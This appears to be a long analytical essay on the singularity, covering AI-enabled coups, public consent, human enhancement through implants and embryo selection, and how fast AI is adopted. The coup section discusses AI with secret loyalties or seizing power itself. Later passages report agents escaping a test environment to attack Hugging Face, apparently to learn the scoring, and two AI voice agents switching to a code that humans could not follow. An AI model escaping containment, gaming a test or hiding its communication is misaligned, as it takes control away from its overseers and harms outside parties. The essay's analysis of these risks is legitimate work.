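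A small group that relies on AI still needs the cooperation of the many people who keep chip factories and power stations running, and they could stop work. This is a good argument against the idea that a few people could soon run a country alone, but it is less convincing against a coup, which doesn't require replacing the entire economy. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while most people waited to see who would win. Afterwards, power station workers went back to work under the new government because they needed the wages and the electricity.

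Competition between laboratories is a better defence. If several companies have systems of similar strength, governments can use the others against a group that misuses one of them. This protection would be weak if a rapid intelligence explosion gave one company a large lead. It would also do little against a head of state, who could already command an army and would need only obedient AI, even if others had AI that was just as good.

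A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI carrying out their plan, because most people would oppose the coup. They would have to trust the AI, which could then take power for itself if it had aims of its own. The reader therefore thinks attempted coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody seizes power, not ones in which AI would have seized it anyway. The risk of losing power to the AI should discourage careful plotters, but it also makes reckless ones more dangerous to everyone.

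The argument also depends on whether AI systems would refuse orders for a coup. They could be more reliable than soldiers in one way, because a developer could train every copy to refuse, and no copy would be frightened or greedy. But soldiers decide separately, whereas one change to a model could remove the refusal from all its copies at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that, in addition to good training, independent auditors look for secret loyalties and several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

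The argument that a technical elite could stage a coup is strongest if AI becomes able to replace most workers and soldiers while one group is far ahead in AI. Neither condition holds today. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that the need for workers' and soldiers' cooperation has been an important protection against coups, and a society could lose that protection without anyone planning a coup. For example, a government might automate its army just to save lives or money.

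### Letters, promises and public consent

Several groups have tried to bring more people into the decision or to place outside checks on the companies. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and well-known people who agree on little else. Unlike *The Plan to Singularity*, the statement requires public support, so proof that a machine was safe would not be enough to justify building it. But the statement doesn't define how much support is enough, who counts as the public, or who would measure their support.

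In July 2026, AI company employees called for action in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a similar title that proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that it will not slow down alone and that it sees coordination and international cooperation as useful only if the whole industry takes part. That is a reasonable position for a company that expects to be overtaken, but it means that the most important part of the proposal depends on competitors or governments.

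At the end of September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. An outside auditor could discover problems that managers would rather not publish. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Anthropic already has a board committee for safety and risk. Its members, according to The Standard, are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both may be capable overseers, but neither represents the public.

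Polls suggest that Americans would not readily consent to the present course. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and the answers may depend on how it worded the questions. People can also favor waiting for proof of safety without considering what they might lose by the delay.

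The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the subject, found a similar gap between experts and the public in an April 2025 report. Among AI experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts may understand the technology better, but many of them also earn a living from it, and knowing how a system works doesn't help much in deciding how much risk other people should accept.

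Both surveys covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the people a singularity would affect. Opinion elsewhere may be quite different, and people in poorer countries might have more to gain from rapid progress or less protection if it goes wrong. A worldwide survey would be slow and expensive, but it would cost little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have promised to spend on computing power.

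## Whether people can be enhanced as fast as machines improve

Kurzweil, Altman, Pearce, and Yudkowsky and Soares want human enhancement for different reasons, but they all need it to arrive in time to matter. Whether it does depends on how much each enhancement adds to a person and how long people have to wait for the next one. Small gains can add up to more than large ones if they come often enough. A 5% improvement every four months multiplies a quantity almost 39 times in 25 years, while a technology that doubles it once a generation has only doubled it by then.

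### The pace of the machines

METR measures progress in AI with tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long skilled people take. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR's figures for individual models fit this fairly well. The horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or a doubling every four and a half months.

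METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and those tasks are tidier than most real jobs. A system with twice the horizon isn't twice as intelligent, and nobody knows how to convert hours of task length into IQ points or words per minute. It is easier to compare how long people and machines take to improve. At one doubling every four months, task length grows eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in three years.

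### What implants can do

Brain implants work in adults, so nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the parts of the brain that control movement or speech. When the patient tries to speak or move a finger, software translates the brain's electrical activity into words, letters or movements of a cursor.

Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, has used a speech implant at home for two years (UC Davis Health, 2026). He has communicated more than 183,000 sentences with it, at an average of 56 words per minute, and rated 92% of the sentences as accurate or mostly correct. In controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got over 99% of the words right.

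Judging by three reported results, brain implants for communication became much more reliable between 2023 and 2026 but no faster. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a Stanford trial of a speech implant that reported its results in 2023. That same year, Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reached a median of 78 words per minute with another speech implant. Both systems got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes patients who type by attempting finger movements, one of whom reached 22 words per minute with an error rate of 1.6%.

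The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a way to convert such speeds into bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count five characters per word, and only about one bit per character because readers of English can often guess the next letter. The table applies their conversion to each speed.

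| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, Brown University | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with a Neuralink implant, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, UC Davis, average at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, Stanford | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist using a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for its speech trial | 140 | 11.7 |
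| Recommended pace for narrating a presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

Every implant in the table is slower than ordinary speech. Harrell communicates at about 5 bits per second, a twentieth of the 100 that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients, but this is enough for him to talk with his family and colleagues.

Neuralink also reports rates for moving a cursor. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, several Neuralink participants have matched or exceeded this range, and one of them passed 10 within his first week. These rates are for choosing targets on a screen, so they can't be compared with the figures for English text. They also vary with the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse. Fast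 brain links currently require surgery, and the same study measured less than 0.5 bits per second for Brainfingers, a headband that doesn't.

### How many people have implants, and what the companies plan

Few people have had that operation. A 2024 review by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in all trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces up to the end of 2023. Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants by January 2026. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company put the number at more than 30 in November 2026. With the other companies and university groups, the total is probably in the low hundreds at most.

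Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's claims about these patients. Some of the threads in the first patient's brain pulled back after the operation. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says the device has caused no serious adverse events. The company has a financial interest in these claims, but the patients' own accounts support the claim that the implant is useful. One patient, a medical student, uses it for up to 17 hours a day.

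In November, Neuralink also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial called LINK, the kind of late-stage trial a company needs before applying to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that the announcement didn't give the number of participants or the trial's length, and that the implant remains experimental.

Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, suggests that one round of development takes about three years. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists it as an early feasibility study that runs from October 2025 to October 2028. If it meets its goal of 140 words per minute, people who can't speak will be able to speak at a nearly normal pace by the end of the trial. Over the same three years, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nine times at the recent rate.

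Merge Labs, Altman's company, is at a much earlier stage. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in funding and a plan to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without placing anything in brain tissue, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). The founders say recent breakthroughs by their team and others convinced them this is possible. Avoiding brain surgery would remove the main reason healthy people don't have implants. But Merge says it thinks about this work "in decades rather than years", even though Altman, its co-founder, expects superintelligence much sooner.

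### Whether thinking is the bottleneck

Musk wants a faster link to AI because he finds fingers too slow for communicating with it. Zheng and Meister estimate that people think, perceive and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing, and argue that his fingers are therefore not the problem.

An advanced typist produces ten characters per second, or about 10 bits. If the hands were the bottleneck, people should be much faster at tasks that need little or no movement. Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorizing one takes in 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, but turning should take far longer if their hands were holding them back. In another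 contest, the record holder memorized a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the eyes are not the limit either.

If the estimate is right, a person makes only 10 bits' worth of choices each second and would leave a link that can carry a million bits per second almost empty. The link could send data to the person much faster, but the person would still take it in at roughly the pace of reading or listening. Zheng and Meister suggest that a telephone would serve Musk just as well.

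The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough centre. Their own table of measurements runs from about 5 to 50, with 28 to 45 for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a rate of 39 for speech across 17 languages, three times the figure for English narration in the table above. Much of that gap comes from the method of counting. The rate is low if the calculation takes into account everything said so far, because most words are then predictable, and high if it uses only neighbouring syllables. With either method, ordinary speech is already near the upper end of what people can do by the same measure, so a perfect link might make someone a few times faster, but not thousands of times.

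The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body, and would be vastly higher if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, however, he found the argument "pretty airtight". His objection matters for a robotic limb that has to keep its balance. It does little to support Musk's plan, because people would want to share their thoughts with an AI rather than unconscious control signals.

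In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts that human behaviour is slow but denies that slow links between brains and computers are good enough. Angle heads Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, so he has an interest in the answer. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find the 10 bits that matter, which is why engineers want more electrodes. Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second in benchmark tests of its own device, but that figure measures the implant's capacity, and a person using it would not necessarily communicate faster.

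Angle also argues that people want to see and move, not just receive a description and give orders. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and at the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, but a player who just said "left" or "right" instead of throwing would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to restore sight and movement to people who have lost them, but it gives no reason to think that a faster link would let anyone keep up with a machine.

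The most serious doubt about the estimate, raised by Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is that all the data come from people acting through an ordinary body. There could be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches the hands or mouth, and nobody has measured it. Jiang doubts that it runs many times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. Brain rhythms have stayed much the same in mammals whose brains differ enormously in size. Even if such a stream exists, an implant that read it would pick up words a person was only considering or had decided not to say. The person would have to confirm which ones they meant, which would take time.

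The number of bits also doesn't measure how good a decision is. A chess position typically has 30 or 40 legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. An implant that helped someone find better moves would amplify their ability without making them any faster, and the 10-bit limit doesn't rule that out. But the implant would have to take part in the person's thinking, whereas the implants in these trials only transmit the results.

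Writing information into the brain is less advanced than reading it out. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work, every patient with an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind. Holz and colleagues reported better results the following year, in a trial that placed a 378-pixel chip under the retina of people with advanced macular degeneration. Most of those they tested after a year could read letters again. The chip is valuable to patients, but its 378 pixels are far fewer than the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres, and nowhere near the million-bit link that Vinge imagined.

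Uploading a skill would be harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying one pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, which differ from the first pianist's. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection could change how well people think, which current implants do not attempt. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already test several embryos and choose among them with a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. A short formula gives the expected gain in IQ over an embryo chosen at random:

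expected gain = E(n) × √(R²/2) × 15

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts in the population. The formula halves R² because the variance in scores among full siblings is about half that among unrelated people. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.

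With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score predicts a tenth of the variation, R² is 0.10 and the square root of R²/2 is about 0.224. The expected gain is then 1.54 × 0.224 × 15, or about 5 points.

More embryos help less and less, as the table shows.

| Number of embryos | Gain if R² is 0.10 | Gain if R² is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 11.5 points |
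| 100 | 8.4 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 24.3 points |

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume scores of different accuracy. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which matches the right-hand column and requires a much better score than anyone has. Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated the choice using the scores then available and found a gain of about 2.5 points. The Guardian reported in 2024 that a company called Heliospect was promising customers more than six points from ten embryos, which would require an R² of about 0.135. That is conceivable, but the company had a financial interest in the claim because it was selling the service.

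In practice the gain is likely to be smaller. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some transferred embryos don't lead to a birth. Some of what a score predicts in the population comes from the homes parents provide, and that doesn't differ between a couple's embryos. Most scores also work less well for people without European ancestry.

The delay is a bigger obstacle than the size of the gain. A child born from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would turn 25 in 2052. If AI task length doubled every four months, it would double about 75 times in 25 years. No trend of this kind could last that long, but seven or eight doublings would be enough to take AI from twelve-hour tasks to tasks that take a skilled person about a year of full-time work.

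Shulman and Bostrom discuss shortening the wait through iterated embryo selection. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos, choose the best and repeat. A round might take months instead of decades, and the gains from several rounds would add up. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but doctors can't yet do this for people. Even if it worked, the last round would produce a baby who would still have to grow up.

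### Copying brains

Nobody has completed a cycle of whole brain emulation, so it has no cycle time yet. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly, and more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue.

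A wiring diagram is only part of what a brain emulation needs. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not enough about how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change with experience. To copy a person, engineers would need all of this for that person's brain.

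### People and machines as teams

People can also amplify their abilities by working with a computer that isn't implanted. This route has no long cycle time of its own, because a new AI model improves the team as soon as someone starts using it. But it is uncertain how long the person will remain useful to the team.

Chess provides the longest record. When Vinge proposed teams of humans and computers in 1993, chess programs could already beat almost everyone. He hoped that tournaments for these teams would stimulate work on amplifying human intelligence, just as admitting computers to tournaments had stimulated work on AI. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, tried a similar idea in 1998, in a match in León where he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed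 much of his advantage, because both players could now avoid tactical mistakes.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers mattered more than the strength of the player or the program. As late as 2014, mixed teams won 53 games in an open tournament while programs playing alone won 42.

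The human contribution then faded as programs improved, though the change is hard to date exactly. A player who overrules a top program today is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Correspondence players are still allowed to use programs, but nearly all their games at the highest level end in draws, so the person rarely makes a difference. People remained useful partners for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match, in 1997. That is long enough for a career, but chess programs improved more slowly than today's AI.

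Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in other fields, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They did worst at making decisions and showed more promise at creating things, such as text or images, but few experiments tested creative tasks.

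Adding a person to check an AI's answers can lower the score. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right. The person corrects four of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules ten of its correct answers, so together they get 84 right. To help, the person must know when the AI is wrong, and this becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments up to mid-2023, before people had much experience with chatbots. Newer studies give mixed results:

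- In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors who didn't have it.
- In 2025 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble on product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it.
- Also in 2025, METR timed 16 experienced programmers and found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A follow-up in 2026 suggested that newer tools save time, but METR couldn't measure this well because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

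The doctors worked with an AI that outperformed them and mostly failed to benefit from it, as Vaccaro's pattern would predict. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that AI can greatly improve people's performance, but it had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the people still contributed. The programmers' mistake is worrying because people who can't tell whether a tool is helping them will find it hard to decide when to rely on it.

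Reading speed limits a human partner too. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words per minute as the average for non-fiction, so someone would need seven hours to read 100,000 words that an AI might write in minutes. They also describe a 2025 demonstration in which two AI voice agents discovered that they were both machines and switched from English to a faster code of sounds that no human listener could follow. A person can direct such a team by setting its goals and reading summaries, but can check a smaller share of the work as each instruction sets off more of it.

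There are other good reasons to keep a person in charge of a team, such as having someone take legal responsibility or make sure that the goal is one people want, but doing so doesn't make the team more capable.

### If AI development stopped

The table compares the waiting times, with a doubling of AI task length every four months.

| Route | Gain so far or expected | Time for one round | Doublings of AI task length in that time |
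|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implants | Speech at up to about half the normal pace for people who have lost it | About 3 years for a trial | 9 |
| Embryo selection | About 5 IQ points | About 25 years | 75, if the trend could last |
| Whole brain emulation | None yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human-AI teams | Large over a person alone, but on average a loss against the better partner | Months, with each new AI model | About 1 |

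Teaming people with AI is the only form of enhancement that keeps pace with machines, and it does so because the AI improves. As long as AI advances at anything like this speed, people have no realistic prospect of matching it by changing their own brains.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so their plan begins with a halt. If governments stopped the development of more capable AI, the last column would no longer matter. A gain that took 25 years could still be useful, because machines would be no further ahead when it arrived. Even small gains could then have large effects. If every child in a generation gained 5 IQ points, the share with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. Selection on that scale is unlikely because most parents conceive without IVF, but a smaller programme could still produce some exceptional researchers.

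The halt would have to last a long time. A five-year treaty would allow time for one implant trial, but the children born from the first selected embryos would be only about four years old when it ended. Unless the treaty also covered chip design and research on methods, laboratories could keep improving both during the halt and might advance very quickly afterward.

More time would also help some routes to enhancement more than others. It would allow several rounds of embryo selection, and perhaps enough brain research to make emulation possible. But if Zheng and Meister are right, even fifty more years wouldn't produce an implant that lets a person think faster than about 10 bits per second.

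A halt to AI progress might slow enhancement as well. The Brown University implant relies on a language model to turn its letters into coherent text, and researchers increasingly use AI to study genes and map brains. A treaty that banned all progress in AI would take some of these tools away from people trying to enhance human minds. To avoid this, the treaty would have to allow narrow systems for medicine and biology while banning general ones, and require inspections to check that laboratories weren't passing off general systems as narrow ones.

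## Whether people must change before its effects arrive, or afterwards

Machines may improve faster than people do, but human affairs could go on much as before until somebody puts the machines to use. Vinge wrote that a future without superhuman minds would bring technical riches "never properly absorbed". He seems to have assumed that superhuman minds would solve this problem by using their inventions themselves. If human institutions have to absorb the inventions no matter who makes them, people's way of life has to change before a singularity can have much effect.

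Timing also matters for the other two senses of human nature. Some philosophers want to improve people's motives before technology gives them more power. Others ask whether people would have to change their bodies and minds afterwards to keep a place in the world.

### Adoption as the speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, think that adoption sets the pace. They set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that AI will transform society over decades, through the choices of people and organizations. In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divided the process into four stages:

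1. Researchers develop methods, such as language models that can write programs.
2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early adopters find out by trial and error how to work with the products.
4. Organizations, laws and habits adapt. For example, companies might stop buying software and have AI write programs for each of their teams.

Narayanan expects the fourth stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in programming. He compares it to the electrification of factories. A single steam engine used to drive all of a factory's machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners first tried replacing only the engine, which didn't work. They gained much more once they rearranged the machines along an assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, but this took about 40 years.

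In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI systems start to improve themselves, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. A smarter program wouldn't help much if the hard part is getting many organizations to agree on a replacement. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi similarly criticize writers who treat human-level AI as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

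The history of electricity shows that even a very useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits. That history is weaker evidence about AI because AI, unlike electricity, might do some of the adapting itself, such as working out a better factory layout or teaching workers how to use it. Laws and habits would still take time to change.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, agrees that Silicon Valley is too impatient. He remembers someone pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But he finds it odd to call something on the scale of electricity "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI could arrive gradually and still differ in kind from earlier technologies. The LessWrong version, *ai is not normal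 technology*, argues that AI might transform what it means to be human more than any technology before it. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the pace, because even a change that deep could take fifty years.

### A singularity that feels ordinary

Sam Altman also expects daily life to stay familiar. *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, announced that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. While Narayanan and Kapoor think the large effects will be slow to arrive, Altman thinks they will come quickly and people will get used to them, as each wonder becomes routine and then expected. He imagines AI doing ten years' worth of research in a year or even a month, and robots running the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he expects people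 to find new things to do. He points out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake.

Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Every exponential curve looks this way from every point. If a quantity doubles each year, the next year always adds as much as there is now. An exponential curve therefore has no special point where a singularity could begin, unlike von Foerster's population curve, which went to infinity on a particular date. So Altman's curve doesn't support his claim that humanity is "past the event horizon".

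Altman's version is also hard to disprove. If life feels normal because people adapt, an ordinary day supports his view no more than the view that nothing has happened. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that people have got used to AI mostly by ignoring it. People who have ignored a change haven't adapted to it, and may have to adapt quickly later.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, because he thinks a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Altman's claim also fits poorly with the usual definition, under which human affairs could not go on as before. If that were the case, people would notice more than new tools at work.

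### How quickly people take up AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", but it then changed the question to cover any business function. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) notes that the earlier wording left out uses such as marketing and accounting.

| Date | What the question covered | Share of US firms using AI |
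|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17% to 20% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

The figures up to November 2025 come from EIG, the next row from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the last from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Most of the jump in the autumn of 2025 must come from the new wording. After that, the share rose by roughly half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of all American firms would be using AI by early 2031. At its recent rate of growth, AI task length would have quadrupled in the same eight months.

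Firms have also predicted their own use of AI well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched their plans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms surveyed around the end of 2025 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which is about what happened. This looks like ordinary business planning, with no sign yet of a runaway process.

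The working paper also shows that the share of firms using AI can understate or overstate how much it is used. Large firms use AI more, so the 18% of firms that used it employed 32% of workers. But 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs found a similar gap between using AI and integrating it among small businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are probably keener on new tools than most.

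Other surveys have found higher use of AI but little effect. @IT's Japanese report *AIで生産性は上がらない？* ("Does AI Fail to Raise Productivity?", 2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI, yet 89% said it had made no difference to their productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

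AI use has not always risen, either. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited several signs of a stall in 2025. In one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. The later Census figures suggest that any stall among firms was brief.

Individuals have taken up chatbots much faster. In October 2025, less than three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give millions of people a new feature overnight without changing what they do. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

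Large effects should appear first in software. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not keep up. If writing code takes about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and nothing else faster would raise releases by 30%. The gap would then exist because people still do the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking it, at their old pace. Alternatively, some of the extra code may be worth little.

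### Effects that don't wait for users

All these figures count people and firms that have decided to use AI. They are good evidence about how fast AI's benefits spread through an economy that people run, but they provide very little evidence about AI that can act without anyone first adopting it.

AI research inside a laboratory is one example, since the company that builds the AI can use it immediately. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart on which its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is a long way from automating a whole process, and that a faster process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he worries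 that full recursive self-improvement could remove it. He and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

Narayanan and Vinge disagree less than they seem to, because Narayanan describes a world where people are still the bottleneck and Vinge describes what happens once they no longer are. A rise from 18% to 22% of firms is consistent with people still being the bottleneck, but it doesn't show how long they will remain one.

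AI can also affect people who never chose to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so the attack is a clear counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. Jackson fairly replies that the agents were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

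AI's benefits depend more on people's cooperation than its harms do. If an AI designs a drug, doctors still have to test it and patients have to take it, whereas an attack doesn't require anyone's consent. Slow adoption could therefore delay much of the good from AI while giving less protection against the harm.

### Whether motives should improve first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from a similar imbalance in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human motives are not good enough for the technology people already have:

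1. Doing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Almost any driver could kill several people in a minute, but few people ever get the chance to save as many.
2. Technology increases the harm that a small group can do on purpose, and the harm that millions do together without meaning to, as with climate change.
3. Human motives evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their families and the near future, and feel less responsible for harm they merely allow or share with many others.
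4. Voters have the same motives, so democratic governments struggle to deal with distant or shared dangers.
5. Moral education works too slowly. Researchers should therefore also look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Persson and Savulescu say that people should improve before technology becomes even more powerful, because otherwise they may not survive it. They don't claim that technology will advance only after people improve. In a 2008 article, they warned against raising intelligence alone, since that would help more people build terrible weapons. This warning conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to make some researchers smarter without changing their motives.

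The argument holds only if a treatment reaches almost everyone. If one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A treatment that always worked and reached 99% of them would still leave 80 untreated. The people who most need the treatment are also the least likely to ask for it, so Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water.

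The bioethicist John Harris raised the best-known objection in 2011, arguing that people need the freedom to do wrong. He thought there would be no virtue in making good choices if a treatment made bad ones impossible. Persson and Savulescu answer that a kind person who can't bring herself to torture anyone is no less free than a torturer, and that moral enhancement would only give other people motives like hers. They would also accept some loss of freedom if it prevented a catastrophe.

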